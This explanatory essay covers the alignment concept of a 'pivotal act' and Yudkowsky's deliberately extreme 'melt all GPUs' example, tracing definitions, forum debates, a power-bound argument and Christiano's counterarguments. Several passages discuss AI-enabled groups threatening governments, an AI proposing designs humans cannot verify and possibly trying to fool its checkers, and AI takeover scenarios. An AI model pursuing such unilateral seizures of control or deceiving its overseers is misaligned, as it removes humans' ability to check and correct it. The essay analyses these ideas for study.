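# Why alignment writers illustrated pivotal acts with deliberately extreme examples

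## What a pivotal act is and which examples came first

In AI safety writing, a pivotal act is a single large action that prevents others from building an AI that destroys the world. The term comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. His best-known example is an AI that builds tiny self-replicating machines and uses them to melt every GPU (graphics processing unit) on Earth. Most large AI systems run on these chips. Yudkowsky gave the example in September 2021, during a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo on a chat server set up by MIRI, and said in the same message that he did not plan to do it.

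People who argue that a drastic step is necessary normally describe the step they want taken. Yudkowsky instead described a different one, which frightened some readers, and did not disclose the one he preferred.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. The Overton window is the range of proposals that people can make in public without having them dismissed as unthinkable. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, reliably enough that they can trust it with dangerous tasks. Yudkowsky set a lower standard for alignment than the word suggests in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay listing his reasons for expecting disaster. He wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out one pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

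### Why anyone would need a pivotal act

The argument starts with a short period in which only a very few groups have AGI. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expects this period to last three months to two years at best, and even that assumes a good deal of luck with the social side of the problem. During this period, the groups can all decide not to scale their systems up to a lethal level, but then the technology spreads. In *AGI Ruin* he argued that people cannot simply agree not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere, researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, and other groups trail the leader by only about two years. Once enough groups have the code, one careless group can kill everybody even if most of the others hold back.

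On this view, the first careful group to build an AGI has to use the gap before others build one to change the situation permanently, or at least for long enough, because the later groups may include careless ones. Yudkowsky argued that this takes an AGI because if people could perform the feat unaided, they could do it now, and he knows of no such feat. The group therefore needs to find the least dangerous task that is still big enough to stop the others, and to align an AGI well enough that it can do that task without killing everyone in the process.

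Much depends on the length of the gap. Few governments could negotiate and enforce a treaty in three months, Yudkowsky's lower figure, so the usual political remedies would arrive too late, though ten years might be long enough. One reader who annotated the conversation objected that this picture of the gap contained implicit assumptions he did not share about "takeoff", meaning how fast AI passes from modest to overwhelming ability. Other critics accept the danger but deny that one group should deal with it alone.

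### A guarded definition

The reference text for the term is *Pivotal act*, a page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky set out much of his vocabulary. The page now defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It also labels the term "guarded" to warn readers not to extend its meaning.

Yudkowsky's worked examples show the kind of stretching he meant. In one, an AI is confined so tightly that it can only output proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand. A program verifies each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem has a proof. Such an AI could help mathematicians, and mathematics can help alignment research, but it does not qualify as pivotal because nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world. Yudkowsky made much the same point to Ngo, saying that if an AI could save the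 world just by proving theorems, that would immediately become the obvious research to pursue.

The strict definition of a pivotal act also excludes a good deal of respectable research. A grant applicant might argue that self-driving trucks cause unemployment, that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile to one another, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each of these claims may be true, but trucking jobs are one of thousands of factors in world growth, so their effect on an arms race is tiny. Arbital calls this a bait-and-switch because the applicant raises interest by talking about the end of the world and then works on something with little bearing on it.

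A metaphor about a deck of cards makes the threshold a little more precise. Somebody deals from a deck that contains many ordinary cards and a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. Red aces are good, black aces are fatal, and the dealing continues until an ace or some special card stops it. A card that raises the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the game continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and neither is a card that slows the dealing by 1%.

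The definition doesn't specify where between one percentage point and eighty an act becomes pivotal. The stated reason is that nobody can put solid numbers on such effects, so people have to judge them by kind. That is reasonable, but it means two people can accept the definition and still disagree about most of the interesting cases.

The definition partly explains why the examples are extreme, because any example of a pivotal act has to be something that would transform the world. In practice, the examples have involved technology that nobody has yet. They do not have to be destructive, since making people much smarter would be extreme in scale without damaging anyone's property.

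### The term once covered catastrophes too

Until November 2021, the definition was wider and covered any event that overturned the situation, whether it settled a win or a loss, so an AI that killed everyone was as pivotal as one that saved them. By then, people's use of the term had drifted from that definition. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Arnold recalls hearing the term discussed only from 2020, and much more after MIRI released its 2021 conversations, mostly among people who had picked it up from context. In those conversations, Yudkowsky himself used "pivotal act" for events that saved people.

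On 16 November 2021 another contributor rewrote the page with Yudkowsky's agreement. The contributor complained that people kept asking how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, and that the answer changes completely if destroying the world counts as one, since destroying it looks far easier than saving it. Researchers also had no short, unambiguous term for the good events alone. The rewrite limited "pivotal act" to those events, called the bad ones "existential catastrophes", and used "astronomically significant events" for both.

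One participant in the same exchange tested the definition on a nuclear strike against every chip factory on Earth. The participant judged the strike borderline and concluded that everything both pivotal and good depends on solving alignment. The borderline judgement fits the card metaphor, because if the factories can be rebuilt, the strike slows the dealing but leaves the black aces in the deck. An act's violence or scale is therefore not enough to make it pivotal.

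### What was on the list

Most of the early examples stayed on the page after the rewrite, under new headings.

| Example | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| An unaligned AI takes over the universe | Pivotal | Existential catastrophe |
| A very detailed brain scan leads quickly to an unaligned brain-like AI | Pivotal | Existential catastrophe |
| Enhancement that makes some humans significantly smarter than any unenhanced human | Pivotal | Potential pivotal act |
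| Uploading humans and running them at speeds closer to an AI's | Pivotal | Potential pivotal act, using a limited AGI |
| Preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences | Pivotal | Potential pivotal act, using a limited AGI |
| Nanotechnology that gives its operators a direct route to another item on the list | Pivotal | Potential pivotal act, using a limited AGI |
| A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies | Borderline | Borderline |
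| Widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 | Borderline | Borderline |
| Curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis, making a billion dollars | Not pivotal | Not astronomically significant |

The "limited AGI" is what Yudkowsky calls a Task AGI, a system that carries out a bounded job for its operators and does not run the world on its own judgement. The other change in the rewrite was to add limited AGI to the headings. Three of the four good examples now explicitly required one, and the exception was human intelligence enhancement.

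Uploading is the most detailed example. A Task AGI is instructed to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. It then uploads, say, fifty researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, which gives each of them about 27 years per calendar day. This counts as pivotal because the researchers are no longer racing everyone else at equal speed, so they have time to check their work. They might still fail to solve alignment, and the upload alone would not save anyone.

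The item about hostile superintelligences is the closest to the GPU example, but it is much vaguer because it gives a result without a method. It adds in parentheses that "in the nice case" the prevention would be temporary and cause only acceptable collateral damage. This could mean a patient campaign of sabotage, a worldwide inspection system or something much worse, but nothing in the list suggests melting chips. The list is also less warlike than the later argument over pivotal acts might lead readers to expect, since half of its good examples are ways of making human thinkers better or faster.

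### Teaching devices or real candidates

Did anyone mean these things seriously? Two participants in a forum discussion disagreed about it while the older definition was still in place.

The discussion began with uploading, which one participant said creates a safe setting for further research. That participant asked whether any pivotal act would leave people working for years in an unsafe setting. The second participant suggested shutting down all rival AGI projects, for instance by destroying or disabling their hardware and keeping them from getting more, and cited the item about hostile superintelligences as support. The first replied that the world would still be much safer afterwards, and that these were in any case unlikely hypotheticals whose "purpose is pedagogical". The first participant also knew of no pivotal act attached to anyone's actual research agenda.

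The other participant accepted neither point. They argued that after such a shutdown, one group would hold an extremely powerful AI that obeys human commands, many people and governments would want to take it, and the group's unilateral action would have destabilised relations between states. They also thought the listed examples looked realistic, meaning that MIRI, or at least Yudkowsky, would consider doing them after building a safe and powerful Task AGI.

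When asked for a reason to think otherwise, the defender of the pedagogical reading gave an argument that equated "realistic" with "likely". By this definition, uploading researchers is realistic only if it is likely to come first and alignment researchers are likely to control the AI that makes it possible. The defender considered the combined probability small. But by the same standard, only the acts that need the smallest lead over rivals would be realistic, and it might take an AGI to think of one. The defender conceded that the definition might not be useful.

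The other side had claimed only that a person would seriously consider the act if the chance arose, which can be true even if the act is unlikely. However, neither side produced a statement from Yudkowsky or MIRI.

The best evidence that some items on the list were candidates is on the page itself. Yudkowsky presented the central question about limited AI as a choice of task: which good pivotal accomplishment would make an AI that does that thing, and not some other things, much safer to build? That question only makes sense if some of the items are candidates. The list also includes curing cancer, to show readers where the concept stops. "Would consider" seems the right strength for the claim, because the page falls well short of showing that MIRI planned to do any of these things.

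Another participant in the discussion imagined an operator commanding an AI to provide the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, disturb the current world order as little as possible, and interpret all of this as intended. This is a pivotal act in its mildest form. The GPU example has the same aim but lacks the concern for limiting disruption, and it came with a disclaimer that the Arbital list never had.

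Yudkowsky has given several reasons for using the example of melting all GPUs. In his conversation with Ngo, he said that it conveys roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, and that he can tell an outraged listener that he does not actually plan to do it. The example also let him avoid naming the act he really had in mind, which he described only as easier to align and equally far outside the Overton window. He gave another reason in a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a post by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who thinks that many institutions could reach the same safe outcome step by step. Yudkowsky wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are, because vague proposals easily sound less frightening.

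## Yudkowsky's 2021 explanation of the GPU example

Yudkowsky brought up the GPU example in answer to Ngo's question about which types of AI he had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Their conversation, which Nate Soares of MIRI moderated, began on 5 September 2021 with the question of how hard alignment is. Ngo agreed at the start that people would find it very difficult to align an arbitrarily capable AI. But he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because he expected AIs to do most of the work at some point, in which case people might never face the hardest version of the problem.

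Yudkowsky answered Ngo's question by saying that he meant an AI able to carry out a pivotal act, and by explaining why he thinks somebody has to carry one out. He gave the GPU example only after this, in a remark that began with "parenthetically". He wrote that no act big enough to qualify is politically acceptable, perhaps not even within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people who worry about AI. He called this a separate social problem and said that he usually dodges around it by picking the GPU example.

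Yudkowsky's word "usually" implies that he had used the example before. He was also preparing for an objection that nobody in the chat had made. Ngo's next message, five minutes later, didn't mention GPUs and proposed a different pivotal act for discussion.

MIRI published the conversation that November with a preface by Yudkowsky, who explained that he had arrived with guesses about where other people would get stuck, which made some of his answers look like digressions. He also asked readers not to call any scenario his "main" one, because that would be a guess about what he thinks. He wanted them to report only what they saw, which was that he sketched a hypothetical in a conversation in September 2021. This is a fair request for one paragraph of a chat log, but Yudkowsky later defended the GPU example in other discussions, so it wasn't a slip.

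### What the example has in common with a workable act

Yudkowsky meant the example to be representative in its power and its distance from the Overton window. Aligning an AI to carry it out would be harder than aligning one to carry out the act he would prefer, so he can say that he does not plan to do it.

The right level of power is enough to "flip the gameboard", as Yudkowsky put it to Ngo, so that the other groups can no longer carry on as before. According to a comment in a separate forum thread, the machines would have to melt all the GPU farms and also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. Otherwise the owners could buy new chips, and the operation would cause only a brief and costly delay. AGI development would then stop until somebody lifted the ban.

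A commenter in the same thread raised two objections to the idea that the example has this much power. The first was that ordinary processors (CPUs) can do much of the work that GPUs do. The commenter recalled a paper from about five years earlier in which a farm of CPUs was competitive with the GPUs of the time, though its authors may all have worked for Intel, which had an interest in that result. The commenter also thought that chip designers could study the machines, work out how they tell a banned GPU from a permitted CPU, and build an AI chip that fools them. To prevent both workarounds, the machines might have to destroy many more kinds of chip, and each additional kind would do more damage to the economy.

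One reply granted that the group might need to make further moves, but said that a group able to do all this could make those too. That is probably true, but it makes "melt all GPUs" shorthand for a longer campaign. The example then shows what a group could do with such an AI better than it shows which act would be sufficient. Yudkowsky's disclaimer doesn't address this objection, because he called the example too hard to align and did not say that melting the chips would fail to stop AGI. In *AGI Ruin* he called it a mild overestimate of the power required.

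Readers cannot check the comparison on political acceptability because Yudkowsky withheld the other act, but they can see that the GPU example is unacceptable to most people. Chips are expensive private property all over the world, and one commenter described destroying them as an act of war.

### Why it is harder to align than necessary

In Yudkowsky's version, the machines replicate themselves, operate in the open air and melt GPUs and nothing else. Much of the difficulty lies in melting nothing else. In the forum thread, he listed some of what the AI would have to get right. The machines would have to survey the whole surface of the Earth, find the GPU farms and cope with bacteria, all without damaging any people or vital infrastructure. An error in any of these tasks could do harm everywhere the machines go.

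Another participant in the thread compared this with cruder ways of stopping AI. They thought it would be relatively straightforward to set civilisation back a generation through a catastrophe, but really hard to make a swarm that destroys some computers and spares others. The swarm would have to recognise computers and deal with computations spread over many ordinary machines. The participant also asked why building an AI that destroys anything above 10^15 operations per second, "except humans, of course", should be much easier than alignment itself. The exception is a joke, but it illustrates that a simple rule for the machines will cover cases nobody wanted it to cover.

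Yudkowsky had already accepted the general point. He told Ngo that the machines would need "tons and tons of alignment work" and that people should do something else.

Ngo suggested "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can" as an alternative pivotal act. Yudkowsky replied that this would need extreme levels of alignment, and that anyone able to do it safely should first do something less demanding. He ranked the kinds of work an AI might do by how dangerous they are. He considered engineering nanosystems lethally dangerous, but less so than writing AI code or modelling human psychology in great detail, both of which he thought solving alignment would require. He hoped that if people survive at all, they will do so with a superintelligence that only engineers nanosystems.

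He objected to the GPU example because it releases tiny machines into an environment full of details that the AI has to handle correctly, not because it uses tiny machines. He expected the first usable alignment method to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics that the job doesn't require. Only 2% of it, by his estimate, would consist of letting the AI think about one dangerous topic without coming up with a strategy that kills everyone. An AI that directs machines through cities, forests and data centres has to think about many topics, so few could be excluded.

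Ngo did not accept the ranking. He said his position depended on this point, and argued that solving intellectual problems seems less dangerous than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its programmers call the task. If Ngo is right, the least dangerous pivotal act might look like a research project and would shock far fewer people than the GPU example does. So whether pivotal acts are typically as politically unacceptable as the GPU example depends partly on a technical disagreement that the two did not settle that day.

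Ngo also suggested using surveillance to restrict the spread of AGI, and persuading world leaders to restrict its development. According to Ngo's summary, Yudkowsky replied that real politics would not allow either to the degree required. Having an AI do the persuading instead would mean aligning it in the very dangerous domain of superhuman manipulation.

This objection is odd coming from someone who says that every pivotal act, including the one he prefers, is politically unacceptable. The difference is probably that surveillance and treaties need many governments to agree and keep agreeing, whereas a group with a powerful enough AI could melt GPUs without anyone's agreement. But the group would still have to get the AI, keep it, and deal with governments afterwards.

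### The political problem he could not solve

Someone in the forum thread asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government, or a coalition of governments, to back the team that melted the GPUs. If not, the questioner expected the nearest authority to arrest the team as soon as it acted, confiscate the AGI, and force the team to use it for other goals.

Yudkowsky replied that melting all GPUs is indeed an unrealistic pivotal act, "which is why I talk about it". He repeated that the machines pose a much larger alignment problem than the least difficult act he could see. He added that if somebody solved that problem anyway, an AI that could safely guide machines across the Earth to find and melt GPUs could probably melt other things with little extra difficulty, or show convincingly that it could. The team could then protect itself by threatening the governments that came for it.

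That answers the question about arrest, but it makes the example more alarming, because the team now holds a weapon that works against any object anywhere. It also assumes that the team has reached the point of acting, and Yudkowsky knew of no realistic way to get there in anything like the current world, even with the alignment problem solved. The best he could imagine was that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, might form a closed-off team or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. He did not expect any of the current owners of the big AI laboratories, or their local governments, to go along knowingly with a deliberate pivotal act, though he did expect them to keep making AI more powerful until it destroyed the world, so long as nobody seemed to be doing that on purpose.

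Yudkowsky called this a further sociological problem. He thought it looked much less impossible than alignment, but said he did not know how to solve it. He counted it as part of the difficulty of any pivotal act, which includes whatever the group has to do before and after the act to stop things from falling apart.

The questioner was surprised that Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act had a significant political component, and suggested that he say so more often, for instance on the Arbital page. They worried that somebody might solve alignment by a miracle while the easier political problem remained unsolved because nobody had worked on it. They also doubted that Singapore would be enough, because many larger governments would want to seize the AGI and the team, and a small state would come under enormous legal and diplomatic pressure after destroying so much of other people's valuable property.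 Someone suggested in reply that Singapore would be a less attractive target with an ally that could find and melt arbitrary objects, which again treats that ability as a threat.

In the chat with Ngo, Yudkowsky had treated political unacceptability mainly as a difficulty in talking about pivotal acts. The GPU example gets around that difficulty, or at least lets the conversation continue. In the forum thread, the same unacceptability was an obstacle to carrying out an act, and a different example would not remove that obstacle. His admission also applies to the act he preferred, since he did not expect owners or governments to go along with any deliberate pivotal act.

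### Does the denial reassure anyone?

Yudkowsky told Ngo that if someone responds to the example with "How dare you?!", he can reply, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that." In the forum thread, he called such people children who get indignant about doing anything other than letting the world end miserably, and he described his reasons for never melting the GPUs as "child-reassuring". This suggests he saw their outrage as an interruption to get past. His description poorly fits someone who objects to a small group destroying other people's property all over the world.

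A reader of the published conversation thought the reply could not work, and asked, "Has this reassured a single concerned person, ever?" The reader imagined someone taking offence because Yudkowsky seems to advocate an act of war. Yudkowsky would then tell them not to worry, because he only advocates something similarly extreme, which he openly says is also outside the Overton window.

Another commenter replied that the indirection reassured them. They thought Yudkowsky was right to speak this way because policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms, and that the indirection makes it clearer that the discussion is theoretical and that he is not advocating "that specific intervention".

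The phrase about norms is the title of a 2023 essay by Ngo, *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, which uses a distinction drawn by the writer Chris Leong. Under decoupling norms, a speaker can ask listeners to judge whether a claim is true and set aside what it might imply. Under contextualizing norms, listeners expect the speaker to address the implications and may regard silence about them as evasion. An index page on *decoupling vs contextualizing* at LessWrong, a forum where many of these arguments take place, describes the two as ends of a spectrum. Ngo placed LessWrong close to the decoupling end and policy discussions towards the contextualizing end.

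His example is the claim that a child's death by accident is worse than an old person's murder, all else equal. Philosophers who compare outcomes would not take this as support for killing old people to save children, but people in a policy discussion could take it as at least a partial endorsement unless the speaker qualified it. Similarly, someone who says that a world without GPUs is better than a world without people may appear to recommend melting the GPUs.

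The indirection is useful because Yudkowsky wants to discuss how large a pivotal act must be, and he knows that many listeners will treat any act he names as a proposal. If he names one he has already rejected, he can discuss its size and correct anyone who thinks he is proposing it. He also answers people who fear self-replicating machines in the open air, because he agrees that releasing them would be a mistake.

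But listeners who follow contextualizing norms will also ask what the rest of Yudkowsky's remark implies. He told Ngo that somebody has to perform a feat of this kind if humanity is to survive, and that "we should do some other thing instead" of melting GPUs. In the same message, he denied planning one scheme and supported carrying out another from the same class. The commenter who found him reassuring also defended him only on the narrower point, since "that specific intervention" refers to melting GPUs. Someone who objects to the whole class, because they don't want one group to decide such a thing for everyone, has no reason to feel reassured.

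Yudkowsky's reason for rejecting the GPU scheme makes this worse. Ngo's essay lists several grounds on which a person might prefer the outcome of a war and still refuse to start it. They might have a moral rule against starting wars, or worry that endorsing some wars makes others more likely. They might have the power to start one only because others trusted them not to. If many others disagree about the facts or have different values, starting the war alone may also be a kind of defection, because it breaks a restraint that everyone would do better to keep. Yudkowsky used none of these grounds when he explained the example, either to Ngo or in the forum thread. He said that the machines are too hard to align. This engineering reason would disappear if alignment became easy enough, while an outraged listener is more likely to want to hear that he would refuse even then.

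Still, the questioner's phrase "similarly extreme" is accurate if it refers to how people would receive the act, but a guess if it refers to how much the act would destroy. An act can be as far outside the Overton window as melting GPUs without being as violent. The human enhancement on the Arbital list, for instance, need not destroy anything. Yudkowsky left room for the guess by not naming the act, and his remarks about threats and about governments that would not knowingly agree made it a natural one.

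A commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that contextualizing is really a norm, and thought that most people cannot reliably hold two statements and the relation between them in mind at once. On this view, people who hear that one thing would imply another forget the relation and remember the speaker as asserting both. Yudkowsky's listeners have more to keep track of. They have to remember that the GPU act stands in for a different act, that the two are similar in power and unacceptability, and that he rejects the GPU act because it is harder to align. Those who lose track of this are likely to remember him as wanting to melt all the GPUs.

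A reply to that commenter, about a different statement of Yudkowsky's, said that speakers can easily make such sentences clearer. Yudkowsky could have done so here by saying that he wanted somebody to do something about as drastic as the GPU example, but not the example itself. That wording would have been easier to follow and probably less reassuring.

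## What the example shows about required power

Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that melting all GPUs takes about the right amount of power for a pivotal act. In points 5 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, he made this part of an argument that any AI strong enough to stop everyone else from building a lethal AGI is also strong enough to be dangerous itself. If he is right, nobody can avoid the alignment problem by keeping their AI weak.

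Point 5 is about weak AIs. An AI is passively safe if it is too weak to do serious damage, whatever its goals are. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is passively safe too, but building one does not stop Facebook AI Research, his standard example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later. When people keep asking him why they can't use AI only for some task that seems safe, he sometimes answers that the task takes thinking that is not passively safe. More often he answers that restricting AI to that task would not stop the rival.

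In point 6, Yudkowsky concludes that the group has to align an AI well enough for one very large task, with "burn all GPUs" as the usual example. In point 7, he rules out an exception, which he calls a pivotal weak act. This would be something that a passively safe AI could do, that people can't already do without AI, and that would prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. He says nobody in his community has named one because none exists.

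### A test for alignment proposals

Yudkowsky also uses the example to test other people's alignment proposals. He asks how they could use their method to align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many clever-sounding proposals, he says, fail this test because the system is either too weak for the job or strong enough that it is no longer easy to align.

Suppose the proposal is an AI that only answers questions, with people reading every answer before they act on it. People don't know how to build machines that hunt down GPUs, so the AI would have to supply the design, or the other groups would carry on developing AI. The readers would then have to judge whether the machines would attack only GPUs, even though they couldn't have produced the design themselves. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an essay by a LessWrong writer called lc, thought that people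 might need months or years to understand such a design and confirm that it would spare humans and the AGI's off switch. The proposal might still work, but whoever makes it has to explain how people would check the design.

A fixed task also keeps people from cheating, perhaps without noticing, by changing how strong an AI they have in mind. Someone with a vague plan can imagine a strong AI when a critic calls the plan useless and a weak one when a critic calls it dangerous, without ever describing one AI that is both useful and safe. If the task is to burn the GPUs, they have to answer both criticisms with the same AI, one strong enough to do it.

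The test is fair only if the GPU example takes about as much power as the group needs. If a much easier act would work, a method could fail the test and still be good enough to save the world.

### The example gives an upper bound

Yudkowsky calls the example of burning every GPU "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" of what somebody would have to do. By his estimate, then, stopping the other groups would take somewhat less power than the example, which shouldn't be read as a minimum.

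Let P(a) be the power that an AI needs to carry out an act a, and let P\* be the smallest such value among all the acts that would suffice. Call the GPU example g. If burning the GPUs would suffice, then g is one of the acts in the comparison, and the smallest value can't exceed its own:

P\* ≤ P(g)

The inequality P\* ≤ P(g) gives an upper bound on P\*. Let S be the highest level of power at which an AI is still passively safe. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires a lower bound, P\* > S, which doesn't follow from the upper bound even if the GPU example requires power far above S.

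Suppose that, on an invented scale of power from 0 to 100, AIs are passively safe up to 30 and the GPU example requires 80.

| Acts known to suffice | What follows for P\* | Would a passively safe AI be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU example at 80 | At most 80 | Unknown |
| GPU example at 80, rival act at 75 | At most 75 | Unknown, and no if 75 is the true minimum |
| GPU example at 80, rival act at 25 | At most 25 | Yes |

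The rival act at 75 is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument. The GPU example would overestimate the required power by only five points, and a group that chose the easier act would still need an AI far above the safe level. The rival act at 25 would be a pivotal weak act and would refute him. But burning the GPUs would still take 80 and would still work, so no one can find out whether an act like the one at 25 exists by studying the GPU example more closely.

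The conclusion follows if the overestimate is "mild", because a P\* only slightly below 80 is still above 30. But Yudkowsky can know the overestimate is mild only if he already knows that no much easier act would work. The argument therefore depends on point 7, which makes that claim.

A single scale of power is a simplification, because an AI can be strong in one field and weak in another, and Yudkowsky considers some fields more dangerous than others. The argument still holds if the numbers represent how dangerous an AI has to be to do the job.

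### Why he needs an overestimate

In *AGI Ruin*, as in the chat with Ngo, Yudkowsky says that the example lets him deny that he advocates burning all GPUs. He writes that he couldn't deny it if the example weren't a mild overestimate of the power required, because burning all GPUs would then be the minimal pivotal task and therefore the correct answer.

This follows from his own advice to choose the least dangerous act that works. If the GPU example were that act, P(g) would equal P\*, and he would have to recommend it. For his denial to be true, the example has to take more power than necessary. But it can't take much more, or it would be a poor guide to how much power people need.

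The parenthesis leaves out some possibilities. The example could also be a gross overestimate, as it would be if the act at 25 existed. Yudkowsky could then honestly deny advocating it, but he would have misled people about how strong an AI they need. Or burning the GPUs might not work at all, and then he would have no reason to recommend it either. His denial is therefore compatible with several answers about how much power is required, and believing it gives nobody a reason to believe his answer.

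### Would burning the GPUs be enough?

The example sets an upper bound on the required power only if the act would work. One commenter on *AGI Ruin* thought the act was far too weak. The commenter expected people to regard it as extreme terrorism, jail the group, rebuild the GPUs and go on with their plans, and thought they might also treat anything to do with AI safety as taboo from then on.

Yudkowsky again counted withstanding opposition as part of the act. He wrote that the group would save the world for an extended period if it could burn all GPUs in clusters larger than four, prevent new clusters and withstand everyone who tried to stop it.

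A defender of Yudkowsky described what this could involve if the group were in Iceland. It would need to stop anyone from bombing its AGI project, and to keep destroying new GPUs until humanity had decided what to do next. If somebody bombed the servers or arrested the researchers, the attempt would have failed. The defender suggested that the AI could help build machinery to move the team and the AGI to the Moon before melting the GPUs. He also found it plausible that the world would give in for about ten years after such an overwhelming display of force, though he would prefer a plan that didn't rely on that.

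By this point the critic had changed his mind about the example. He had taken it for a single act that bought some time, but he now thought "melt the GPUs" was a very bad description of it. He argued that if the group could do all this safely, it could probably build a permanent security service against misaligned AI instead, which would solve nearly the whole problem.

The defender thought that this overlooked a large difference in difficulty. He thought an AI that can safely carry out any task people can easily specify would be orders of magnitude harder to build than one that can melt the GPUs and supply a Moon base for ten years. He expected the first aligned AGIs to be only just safe enough for a very limited set of tasks, so an extra six months of work could turn success into failure. The critic objected that the AI would have to understand people to protect the team from soldiers and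 missiles. The defender replied that a team on the Moon could do without that kind of help for a long time. The critic partly conceded the point, provided that the team really could do without an AI that models humans.

Counting the reaction is a fair way to define success, but it makes the example harder to use as a measure. If melting the chips takes 80 on the invented scale, also resisting every army on Earth and policing new factories may raise that to 90. Readers who think only of the melting will misjudge the power required, as the critic did.

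Part of that extra power is also needed for a fight that the act itself starts. A group that destroys everyone's chips has to withstand the anger that follows, and it would need less protection if governments objected less to what it did. This is some reason to think the GPU example overstates the required power by more than a little, at least if a less hostile act could also stop the other groups.

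The objection that burning GPUs wouldn't work doesn't support the hope that a weak AI will be enough. If an act that requires power of 80 fails, it no longer sets an upper bound on P\*, which may be higher than 80. Another commenter took the objection in that direction, arguing that any real pivotal act would turn the AI team into a world government run with the help of an AGI.

### Less demanding work for an AI

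The more serious challenge is that something much easier might be enough. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised it in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which he published two weeks after *AGI Ruin*. He called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. In his view, aligned AIs can reduce the danger through several steps, none of which has to be pivotal on its own: speeding up alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise use to grow explosively.

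The definition of P\* compares only single acts, so it would miss the possibility that a long programme of work suffices even though none of its steps would alone. Such a programme requires only as much power as its hardest step. If every step takes 25 or less, passively safe AIs can do the whole programme, and the minimum power for a single act no longer matters.

Yudkowsky replies in *AGI Ruin* that help of this kind doesn't stop anybody from destroying the world. His example is an AI at the level of GPT-4 arguing on Twitter about everything with good scientific evidence. He thinks this would be cool, but that Facebook AI Research would still destroy the world six months later. If somebody stopped that laboratory, an open-source project would do it a year later. But this example is easier to dismiss than the research Christiano was mostly talking about. Research could change what the careless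 groups are able to do safely.

Yudkowsky had told Ngo that alignment research takes more dangerous kinds of thinking than designing nanosystems does. That would put it above the GPU example on the scale, perhaps at 90. Christiano would put much of it far lower. He expects AIs to be useful for generating ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time they can double that pace, they can also greatly speed up alignment research, though he grants that this doesn't make the problem go away.

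They also disagree about whether people could check the results. In point 30 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI's plan for a pivotal act has to rely on facts about the world that people don't know, so people can't work out all of its effects beforehand. He says that an output people could check and then safely use to save the world would be another kind of pivotal weak act, and that none exists. Christiano answers that in almost every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. This is a good reason to expect AI to help with ordinary research, but a weaker reason to trust a design from an AI that may be trying to fool the people who check it, which is the case that worried Yudkowsky.

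The level of capability at which an AI stops being safe matters as much as the difficulty of the work. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that there is a lot of room between human intelligence and the level at which an AI would decide to take over the world, and that AIs in this range could help to solve alignment. Yudkowsky allowed that an AGI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. If these remarks show where the safe range ends, it ends somewhere within the range of human ability. Ngo would put the limit higher, in which case a safe AI could perform more pivotal acts.

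Yudkowsky described a world in which a weak pivotal act would exist. In it, aliens have promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence as soon as somebody gives them a machine-readable proof of the ABC Conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. People could then try to build a shallow system that finds the proof by learning a huge number of patterns through self-play, without understanding mathematics as deeply as humans do. He wasn't sure that this would work, but it was consistent with his model of intelligence.

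The story shows that Yudkowsky's claim in point 7 is about the world as it is, and that he has no proof that a weak act is impossible. It is also a counterexample to a commenter's argument in his support, which was that an AI weak enough to be safe can't do anything that a committed group of people couldn't do without it. The theorem prover in the story could prove things that people couldn't, and it would be harmless because it can't do much else. In Yudkowsky's opinion, nobody in the real world would save the world in return for a theorem.

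Another commenter gave a better reason to doubt that weak pivotal acts exist. A pivotal act has to disrupt the plans of other AGI laboratories, which have large resources for defense. An AI that can do this can probably disrupt its own makers' plans too, which makes it dangerous. This reasoning works for sabotage, hacking and melting chips, but it is weaker against Christiano's proposals, because an AI doesn't have to break into a rival's computers to find a mistake in a safety technique or show legislators a danger.

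The need for a pivotal act depends partly on how fast AI improves. One reader traced that need to Yudkowsky's belief that a single AI could rapidly gain enormous power over the rest of the world. If that can happen, many safe and useful AIs are no protection unless somebody stops the dangerous one from starting. Christiano thinks it is very unlikely. He expects that by the time an AI can use nanotechnology to overpower humanity, earlier AIs will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. If he is right, the easier work has time to produce results.

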